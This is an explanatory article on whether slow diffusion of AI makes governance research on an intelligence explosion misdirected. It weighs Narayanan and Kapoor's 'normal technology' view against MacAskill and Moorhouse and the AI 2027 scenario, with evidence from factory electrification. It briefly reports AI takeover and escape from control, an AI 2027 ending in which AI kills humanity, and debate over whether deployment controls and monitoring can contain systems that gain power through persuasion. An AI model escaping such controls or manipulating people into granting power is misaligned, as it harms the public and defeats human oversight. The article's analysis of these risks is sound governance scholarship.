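# The objection that slow diffusion makes governance research on an AI intelligence explosion misdirected

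## What fast-takeoff governance research is, and who objects to it

AI governance is the study of how societies make decisions about artificial intelligence, and of which laws, institutions and agreements would help them decide well. Some researchers in the field start from the premise that AI systems will soon do the research that produces better AI systems, compressing decades of technological change into a few years. They ask what governments and companies should settle beforehand, because there would be little time to do so later. Critics reply that these researchers misunderstand how technology comes to affect society. Hospitals, courts, factories and offices adopt new tools slowly, so the critics expect years of warning and think the researchers are working on the wrong problems.

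### Capability, deployment and diffusion

An AI system's capability is what it can do when someone tests or uses it, even if only its developer has access. Deployment is the use of the system on real tasks. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models for such tasks, including models it has not released. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy until people have built it into how they work. Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries can use it and it prompts further inventions, as electricity and computing did.

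People disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three dates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. The first is when a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when people have worked it into widely used products. The third is when it starts to show in productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Capability and use decouple if capability rises quickly while use in the wider economy lags behind, and much of the dispute is about how dangerous that would be.

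### Two ways to measure a takeoff

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If this feedback is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people have measured that period in two quite different ways.

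AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents two definitions of takeoff speed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it by how long the rise in AI capability takes: decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining it by economic growth. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

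"Slow" is misleading here, because output that doubles in four years grows about 19 per cent a year, while the world economy now grows about 3 per cent. AI Impacts checked whether anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff had ever happened by searching estimates of past world output for any period of n years in which the economy doubled without having previously doubled in 4n years. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, for which records are sparse.

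Bostrom's and Christiano's measures of takeoff can disagree. Suppose a company's models went from human-level to far beyond it in six months, and the company kept them on its own servers. The takeoff would be over by Bostrom's measure but would not have begun by Christiano's, because world output would not have changed. In the current dispute, "fast takeoff" usually means months or a few years at most, and Bostrom would have called most of that range moderate.

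### A century in a decade

The fullest statement of the agenda under attack is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. It starts by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research work that AI systems could do grows, on their estimate, at least 25-fold a year, because companies keep adding chips and models keep getting cheaper to run. They think it likely that AI research effort will match human effort within two decades, and possible that it will do so within one. Total research effort would then grow at closer to the AI rate. They think it more likely than not that a hundred years of technological progress, at the pace of the last century, would then arrive in ten, even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. This forecast does not depend on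 a full intelligence explosion. They give roughly even odds that AI-made improvements to AI software would keep accelerating, and their conservative case leaves out that feedback loop.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. People first walk on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

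In an intelligence explosion, events would speed up, but people and most of the institutions they serve on would not. The authors compare this to a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. They also give a small real example from 2020, when the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least fifteen days' public notice.

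Both sides of this dispute cite the slowness of institutions. The critics expect it to hold AI back, while MacAskill and Moorhouse see it as the source of the danger, since a weapon might arrive years before the treaty that should govern it. Who is right about a given development depends on whether it has to pass through slow institutions before it takes effect, so neither side is likely to be right in every case.

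### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean developments whose handling would significantly affect how well the future goes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers them under ten headings.

| Heading | What the authors have in mind |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests escape control and disempower people |
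| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals |
| Power-concentrating mechanisms | Automated armies and bureaucracies loyal to one leader; coups from inside a government or an AI company |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | Regimes that use surveillance and unwavering AI officials to entrench themselves indefinitely |
| AI agents and digital minds | Liability for what AI agents do; the welfare and rights of systems that may be conscious |
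| Space governance | A race for resources in the solar system, and later for other stars |
| New competitive pressures | Reckless states or firms overtaking careful ones; blackmail with new weapons |
| Epistemic disruption | Persuasion on a mass scale, but also much better fact-checking and forecasting |
| Abundance | Very large gains in wealth, and the question of who shares in them |
| Unknown unknowns | Technologies and ideas that nobody has yet imagined |

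The list includes both vaccine-resistant plagues and the settlement of galaxies, and its items differ in how much they depend on diffusion. Shared abundance requires AI to spread through the economy almost by definition, while a coup by people who control a company's best models might not.

An obvious response is to leave the other problems until we have superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). If it turns out hostile, they won't matter, and if it turns out well, it can solve them for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which will probably come late enough that early work on it has limited value. They think waiting would fail for others, because those problems would arise before superintelligent AI could help. For example, a group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country, and the later, more powerful systems would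 then belong to that group.

Other opportunities are available only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate. Officials and chief executives also serve for years, so whoever holds office when the explosion starts may hold it throughout. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. They could promise now to share, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise.

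Early work can also change who gets AI advice and how soon. The authors observed that in early 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and America could not easily use the strongest publicly available models.

Fast-takeoff governance researchers want data centres and chip supply chains spread across democratic countries, and they want people to consider now what an AI system should do when a president's order may conflict with the constitution. They would like people to agree in advance on a marker for the start of the intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. One suggestion is to speed up algorithmic progress today to leave less room for a sudden jump later. They also want many parties to keep access to frontier AI, which brings them closer to some of their critics than the dispute would suggest.

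### AI 2027

Most people who know the premise of an AI intelligence explosion encountered it as a story. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents at a fictional company take over its research and build smarter and smarter successors. In one possible ending, described in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026), the systems kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. By then the authors had moved their date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and for superintelligence to 2034. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

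In *AI 2027*, research speeds up inside a company first, and most of the world feels the consequences later. Critics mainly dispute this order of events, which matters more for governance than the year in the title. Someone could push every date back by five years and still think governments should prepare for the same sequence.

### An older division within AI governance

The disagreement predates both texts. Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, described it in *AI Governance* (2020), which distinguishes three perspectives. From the superintelligence perspective, the problem is one or a few AI agents with abilities vastly beyond those of humans. From the AI ecology perspective, the problem is a population of systems, many of them more like services or corporations than agents, which together exceed what people can do. From the general-purpose-technology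 perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane versions of it could shift military power, widen inequality or make repression cheaper. Dafoe wrote that the superintelligence perspective is most illuminating if takeoff is fast, and that most economists and policy analysts are closest to the general-purpose-technology perspective.

Dafoe argued that researchers who expect rapid self-improvement to begin soon should concentrate on the few groups likely to build superintelligence, and on those groups' safety expertise and culture. In his view, researchers who think of AI as a general-purpose technology have to look wider, because many of its harms would be structural, meaning that nobody in particular causes them. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, harms that no single person could have averted by behaving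 better. Studying structural harms calls for social scientists and experts in existing policy fields.

Dafoe thought the general-purpose-technology perspective was compatible with a comparable level of risk, spread over more scenarios, and he wanted a varied portfolio of research because he was unsure which dynamics would matter most. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not fit neatly into his scheme. They argue against treating alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as the only problem, and much of their list consists of Dafoe's structural risks occurring over a shorter period. The objection that such research is only about rogue machines therefore doesn't apply to them, though the objection that it gets the timing wrong still does.

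### The critics and what they claim

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that accusation most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They don't mean that those effects will be minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

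Growth economists focus on bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit a whole process however fast the others become. Historians and political scientists supply precedents. Paul David studied how long American factories took to profit from electric power, and Jeffrey Ding has argued that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology widely over those that pioneered it. Not all of these scholars set out to criticise AI governance research. David was writing in 1990, and others have since used his work to do so.

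The objection is that AI changes the world only as people and organisations put it to use, and that habits, laws, safety requirements and physical processes keep adoption slow however capable the models become. Societies will therefore have time to watch the effects and adapt, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies. On this view, research that assumes an intelligence explosion prepares for the wrong problems and lends support to drastic remedies, such as restricting who may build powerful models, that would cause harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

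The argument from slow diffusion does not require AI progress to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and that their case holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Sarma and colleagues describe a group of "economic skeptics" who may expect human-level AI soon and still put economic transformation in the 2040s or later. Other prominent sceptics do expect today's methods to hit a limit. Gary Marcus doubts how far deep learning can go, and Yann LeCun has argued that current types of language model cannot reach human-level intelligence. A model that beat every benchmark would count against Marcus's view but would barely affect the argument from slow diffusion.

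Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a fast takeoff. They expect AI's share in AI development to grow gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives. Their main argument would stand without this prediction, but it relies on their view that AI's benefits and risks arise primarily from deployment and much less from development. Defenders of the research dispute that view, arguing that capability could grow quickly inside a few companies, and do harm, before the wider economy has adopted much AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, saying that its classified capabilities and distinct dynamics need separate treatment. This is a large exclusion, because drone swarms and automated armies are among the first things MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about.

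## The argument that AI's effects wait on deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay to describe a worldview, and they chose not to answer opponents point by point. Five months later Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, condensed the central thesis to one paragraph. They did not set out either text as a proof, but the reasoning runs in five steps:

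1. AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it.
2. Invention, product development, adoption and diffusion run at different speeds, and each has its own limits.
3. Many of those limits lie outside the AI system, so better AI does not remove them.
4. Society therefore has time, and many points at which it can act.
5. Research that assumes there will be no such time is misdirected.

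Narayanan and Kapoor state the last step less strongly. They complain that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects what happens afterwards, such as how criminals and other attackers use AI. They ask for more funding for research on those questions and call research funding an area where compromise is healthy. But they also say they see no need to think about a world further ahead than the one they describe, and much fast-takeoff research is about that later world.

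### Four stages with different speeds

In the essay, invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation means turning those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion comes last. The authors later settled on four stages. Narayanan (2026) illustrated them with software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

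| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models get better at writing code | Scarce hardware; researchers crowding onto the same popular ideas |
| Products and applications | Companies build coding agents on top of the models | Trial and error in real settings, where mistakes cost money or lives |
| Early adoption | Programmers move from casual prompting to more careful ways of supervising agents | The time people need to learn and to change their habits |
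| Adaptation | Perhaps firms write their own software and stop buying it | Reorganising firms and professions; changing laws |

Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades. In July 2026 he said it had not really started, even in software, where people adopted coding agents early.

The second stage is slower than it looks from outside. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers could not safely speed it up by putting thousands of cars that drove badly on the road.

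The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Mistakes like this are hard to catch in advance, which gives cautious institutions a good reason to adopt AI slowly.

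### Limits outside the system

If better AI accelerated every stage, the whole sequence could shrink from decades to months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are external. Testing a new medicine can take thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years. Much of what an organisation knows is not in any document a model could read. Some laws forbid productive uses of AI, often for good reasons, and legislators would have to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their case would survive arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods, because such progress speeds up only the first stage.

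In his keynote, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which implies another. If a company announced that an AI system had built its own successor, that might mean only that a model had tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (automatic adjustment of a model's settings). It might instead mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide, but even then people would still have to run clinical trials.

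But a limit outside an AI system can still depend on what the system can do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars needed decades largely because the software learned so little from each mile, and it expects that to improve along with other AI skills. Clinical trials are a mixed case. A more capable system might choose better drugs, so that fewer trials failed, but each trial would still have to wait for patients to recover or get worse. The third premise is therefore true of some limits and false of others.

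The argument is also partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to AI systems. They stress that human choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If so, people would have to maintain some of the limits against companies and officials who wanted to remove them, and governments could not rely on slow deployment as simply a fact about technology.

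Narayanan and Kapoor have also varied in how far they extend the claim. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it came, would be no exception to the usual patterns of diffusion. But in a footnote to the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which he said might be caused by recursive self-improvement, for example. Someone can reasonably hold a view and still name the event most likely to refute it, but if that event is recursive self-improvement, it seems odd to call research on its consequences misdirected.

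### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the literature on superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. The difference comes from knowledge, tools and technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools.

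According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the usual worry is that more capable systems will acquire more power and people will then lose control of them. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining power. For example, a system that designs bridges better than any engineer has no power over what gets built until someone lets it order the steel.

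Deployment provides the "many points at which it can act" in the fourth premise. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and operators can monitor it as it runs. Engineers can add circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and can restrict it to the data and permissions its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to make a system prove itself on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. On their account, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some as quickly as possible would not be trusted to run a factory.

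Intelligence and power are different things, but people do not always hand over power knowingly. A system that was good enough at persuasion could gain power by talking to the right person. The argument therefore also needs a claim about what AI will be able to do. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Some error in such tasks is unavoidable because the outcomes are partly random, and the paper argues that human performance is already close to that limit.

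The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the level of today's best humans. It suggests that anyone applying the same reasoning in 1980 would have taken professional pundits to be the ceiling. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better than the previous best, and forecasting platforms then did better still by combining many people's judgements.

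Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view. They argue that human ability has never been fixed by biology and that better tools, including AI, keep raising it. They therefore compare AI acting alone with people acting with AI. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They think few important tasks are like chess, while researchers at the AI Futures Project expect many to become so.

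### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

Narayanan and Kapoor also call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that intelligence is not well defined, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale.

Writers at the AI Futures Project answer with a half-joking 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which used the same kind of argument to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is larger than a human, even though there is no good answer to whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if weight is the measure. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no fact about whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

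The reply works because some comparisons do not need a single scale. If one thing exceeds another on every dimension that matters, it ranks higher however anyone weights them. "Superintelligent" could therefore describe a system that outdid people, including people with ordinary AI tools, at every kind of mental work that mattered. The jumbo jet example does not show whether anyone can build such a system or how much power it would have.

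### Gradual growth and the planning horizon

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually. Their opponents at the AI Futures Project do not expect a discontinuity either, but they point out that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

Suppose that a measure of AI capability doubles in twelve months, then again in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The curve has no jumps, but because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never adds up to more than 24, the measure would pass every finite level within two years. Real growth would hit a physical limit first, though perhaps not soon enough to help. Calling the change gradual therefore does not show that there will be time, which depends on how fast the change will be. The Everest reply has less force against the objection's main argument, which concerns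 the delay between capability and its effects.

They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and do not claim that progress will stop there, but they refuse to plan further ahead. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when, they say, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They argue that if the world they describe arrives, people in it will be better placed to prepare for whatever comes next.

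Predicting the details of a distant technology may well be futile, but waiting is safe only if the next stage comes slowly enough for people to prepare once they see it. The authors say they set this horizon because they reject a fast takeoff, so the horizon cannot also count as evidence that society has time. The AI Futures Project authors would want some preparation even if the danger were 25 or 50 years away. They compare the danger to antibiotic resistance and housing shortages, which would be milder today if people had acted decades ago.

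### An almost tautological thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor report that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, and they agree that it is a very weak claim. They think anyone who shares their view of how technology comes to affect society already accepts the thesis, whatever effects that person expects. They consider it worth stating because people who expect superintelligence find their own, contradictory worldview just as obvious.

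The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that it is almost tautological that no jobs will be left if AI can do everything a human can do, but better, and that some will be left if it can't. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that capability determines whether any jobs will be left, but the remark shows how easily either side can build its conclusion into its premises.

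The first premise depends on what "deployment" means. If it covers any use of an AI system, including a company's use of its own unreleased models, the premise is close to true by definition, because a system that nobody runs does nothing. But then it offers no reassurance about what happens inside the company. If "deployment" means release to customers, the premise is an empirical claim, and a single serious harm from an unreleased model would be a counterexample.

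The difference between intelligence and power is also conceptual. Estimating how many years society has requires empirical evidence about how long each stage takes, which limits better AI would loosen, and how fast governments can respond. The distinction is easy to accept, but it is too weak to support a strong conclusion about which research is worth doing.

### From slow diffusion to misdirected research

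Even if diffusion is slow, that does not mean researchers should ignore a fast takeoff, and some of the reasons come from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves.

In the 2025 guide, they object to people who cite ChatGPT's early user numbers as proof of rapid adoption, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". They concede that companies can now deploy new capabilities almost instantly, but say that getting people to use them well is slow. Their first premise, however, ties AI's risks to deployment, which is the fast part. Slow diffusion will therefore delay harms that grow with the number of users, but not harms that a single user can cause.

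The average speed of adoption can also be misleading. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. In its scenario, AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. If five organisations adopt a technology this year and five thousand follow over the next forty years, the average delay is long, but that average doesn't measure what the first five can do in the meantime.

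AI's slow effects give society time only if it responds faster than they arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow regulation is a problem even if diffusion never speeds up. They cite social media, where regulators were slow to act and researchers still argue about which harms the platforms caused. They also cite American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, as a warning about how slowly institutions change. A few extra years of warning about AI may not help much if an agency takes decades to replace its own equipment.

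Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Slow diffusion belongs to the economic argument. Their safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Most fast-takeoff research is about safety and power, so calling it misdirected also requires defending the claim about control, which evidence of slow chatbot adoption in offices does not support.

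Another question is how likely a fast takeoff must be to be worth studying. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome. They give no probabilities for the alternatives because they think such estimates have neither past cases nor a precise model behind them. But the lack of an estimate doesn't show that a fast takeoff is unlikely, and they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. That seems a good reason for some people to work on the other possibility.

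People can disagree widely about the forecast and still agree on the need to prepare, as a debate in November 2026 shows. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both thought the world needed a sensible plan and did not yet have one.

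## Evidence from earlier technologies

Estimates of how long AI will take to change society rest largely on history, especially the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electricity in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) to address a puzzle of the late 1980s, which was that productivity growth had stalled even though businesses had been buying computers for years. The economist Robert Solow had joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that electricity had gone through the same stage almost a century earlier.

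### How factories changed over to electricity

In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

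Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to run machinery a year later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through pulleys and shafts. In 1891, steam was usually still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power.

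Engineers then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Owners could now remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order that work passed through them. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how this allowed factories to be single-storey buildings with lighter walls, materials to move through them faster, and firms to rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. Workers had more discretion, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people.

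David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because political changes freed the utilities from town-by-town regulation and let them build regional networks. It was also unprofitable to replace steam-powered plants that still worked, so many firms switched fully only when they built new factories during the investment boom of the 1920s.

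Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with 1879 set at 100, show how late productivity responded.

| Year | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, and 72 per cent over the next ten years. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

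Critics of fast-takeoff research emphasise that large productivity gains from electricity came nearly forty years after Edison's first power station. Those gains then came within about a decade. An official who judged electricity's importance by productivity would have seen little effect in 1915 and a transformed industry by 1929. The number of motors would have been a better guide, since electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919. The decades of delay would mainly have helped people who were already preparing.

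Electricity was also not the only cause of the surge. More than a million Europeans a year were migrating to the United States before the war, and then new laws, stopped them from 1914. After 1920, industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that the surge came from both electrification and this change in the labour market.

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which David and Wright take as a sign of common causes. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), suggests instead that this breadth owed more to America's willingness to let new businesses destroy old ones than to electricity or the car. If he is right, the forty-year delay depended heavily on American institutions and wages, and nobody should expect AI to follow the same schedule.

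### Investment that the statistics miss

Part of the delay may come from how economists measure productivity. David pointed out in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) that national accounts include the cost of retraining people and reorganising a business but do not count the resulting know-how as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modelled the consequences in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

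Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a year. It buys an AI system and asks ten of them to work out how to use it, so output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity because they don't count the ten workers' development of a better way to run the firm. Later all 100 make goods again, and the new methods raise output to 120. Statisticians now record a rise of a third, which overstates the gain because some of the extra output is a return on the uncounted investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

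Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data on computer hardware and software. Once they counted the missing investment, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level.

The J-curve supports the critics' view that firms must reorganise before a new technology pays off. But it also means that weak productivity growth is poor evidence that little is happening. In the early years, productivity might be flat because AI is not very useful or because firms are still reorganising around it, and the official figures alone don't show which.

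David thought reorganisation on this scale usually took decades, and he warned that firms might spend a lot of money on approaches that failed. He noted that owning an office computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, because people had to learn the software, maintain the machines and agree on how to use them. Even a simple business letter now involved choices about formats, style sheets and backups.

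David also described an error he called "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of old age. People who make it see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles just ahead. He described the opposite error, in which early disappointment leads people to dismiss a technology altogether.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about the rivalry between great powers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies more widely than their rivals, and disputes the theory that they rise by dominating the newest industries.

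Britain's cotton production soared after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, but textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in British productivity and income, as Wellisz explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review of Ding's book. Ding gives more credit to the spread of machinery and the factory system across many industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but American firms were better at applying basic chemical processes across industries, and they also adopted machine tools widely. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s while Japan stagnated.

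Ding attributes these differences largely to education and training. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local uses, as well as a few brilliant inventors. He therefore thinks governments competing over AI pay too much attention to frontier research. He judged the United States better placed than China to develop the skills that AI requires.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues' roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), found much of the history persuasive but questioned its use as a guide to the future. Daniel Drezner objected that Ding gives no way to identify a general-purpose technology in advance. David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, which would make its failure to do so weaker evidence for Ding's theory. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen thought the Japanese case strongly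 favoured Ding, because the rival theory had predicted that Japan would take the lead. But they also asked whether AI might be unique, since it could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers.

Ding's evidence concerns which economies pull ahead over decades. It is a good reason to doubt that the first country to build a powerful model will automatically lead the world economy. It is less relevant to military advantage, which does not always depend on wide adoption. The atomic bomb, for example, changed the balance of power without spreading through the economy.

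### Machine learning before chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor also use evidence from AI itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they discuss about 50 uses of what they call predictive optimization, in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and base decisions on those predictions. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime and whether a child is at risk of maltreatment.

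Most of these systems rely on regression, a decades-old statistical method, and a small number of hand-picked facts about each person. Few use more complex techniques such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none uses transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in this area lags decades behind innovation, largely because complex models are hard to test for safety. Their main example of a failure is Epic's sepsis tool, which missed real cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

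Agencies may also use old methods because modern models predict crime or maltreatment little better than regression does. If so, agencies have no useful innovation to adopt, and the delay doesn't show how fast they would adopt a better one. The sepsis tool's failure in hospitals is a strong argument for caution, but it is weaker evidence that institutions are cautious, because at least some hospitals had put a complex model to use before anyone caught its flaws.

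Much of the two decades spent on self-driving cars went into making them drive safely, so the delay came partly from limited capability and not only from slow diffusion. The case therefore cannot show how long people would have taken to adopt a car that drove well from the start. Cautious road testing and software that learned slowly may both have contributed to the delay. One way to tell how much each mattered would be to see whether later systems reach the same standard with much less driving.

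Radiology supports the critics better, because the software there seemed to be ready. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, since he thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The slides instead show projections of decades of growth in the profession. Narayanan writes that this does not seem to be due to anything radiologists are known to do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. This is evidence that AI can perform a task well without quickly eliminating the job, though the projected growth is itself a forecast.

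### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious adopters and that their cases are out of date. In the 2010s, predicting crime or sepsis was one of the few things AI seemed useful for. To adopt a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay the developer, hire technicians and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants advice from a chatbot only has to open it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institution's involvement. It compares using a chatbot to consulting a junior colleague, which hardly changes how people work.

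One reply, drawn from the history of electrification, is that a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is like the mill owner who put a motor in the basement and kept the old shafts. Both could adopt the new technology quickly because nothing around it had to change, and for the same reason it may have changed little. The 76 per cent figure is evidence that doctors had tried ChatGPT, but not that hospitals had reorganised around it.

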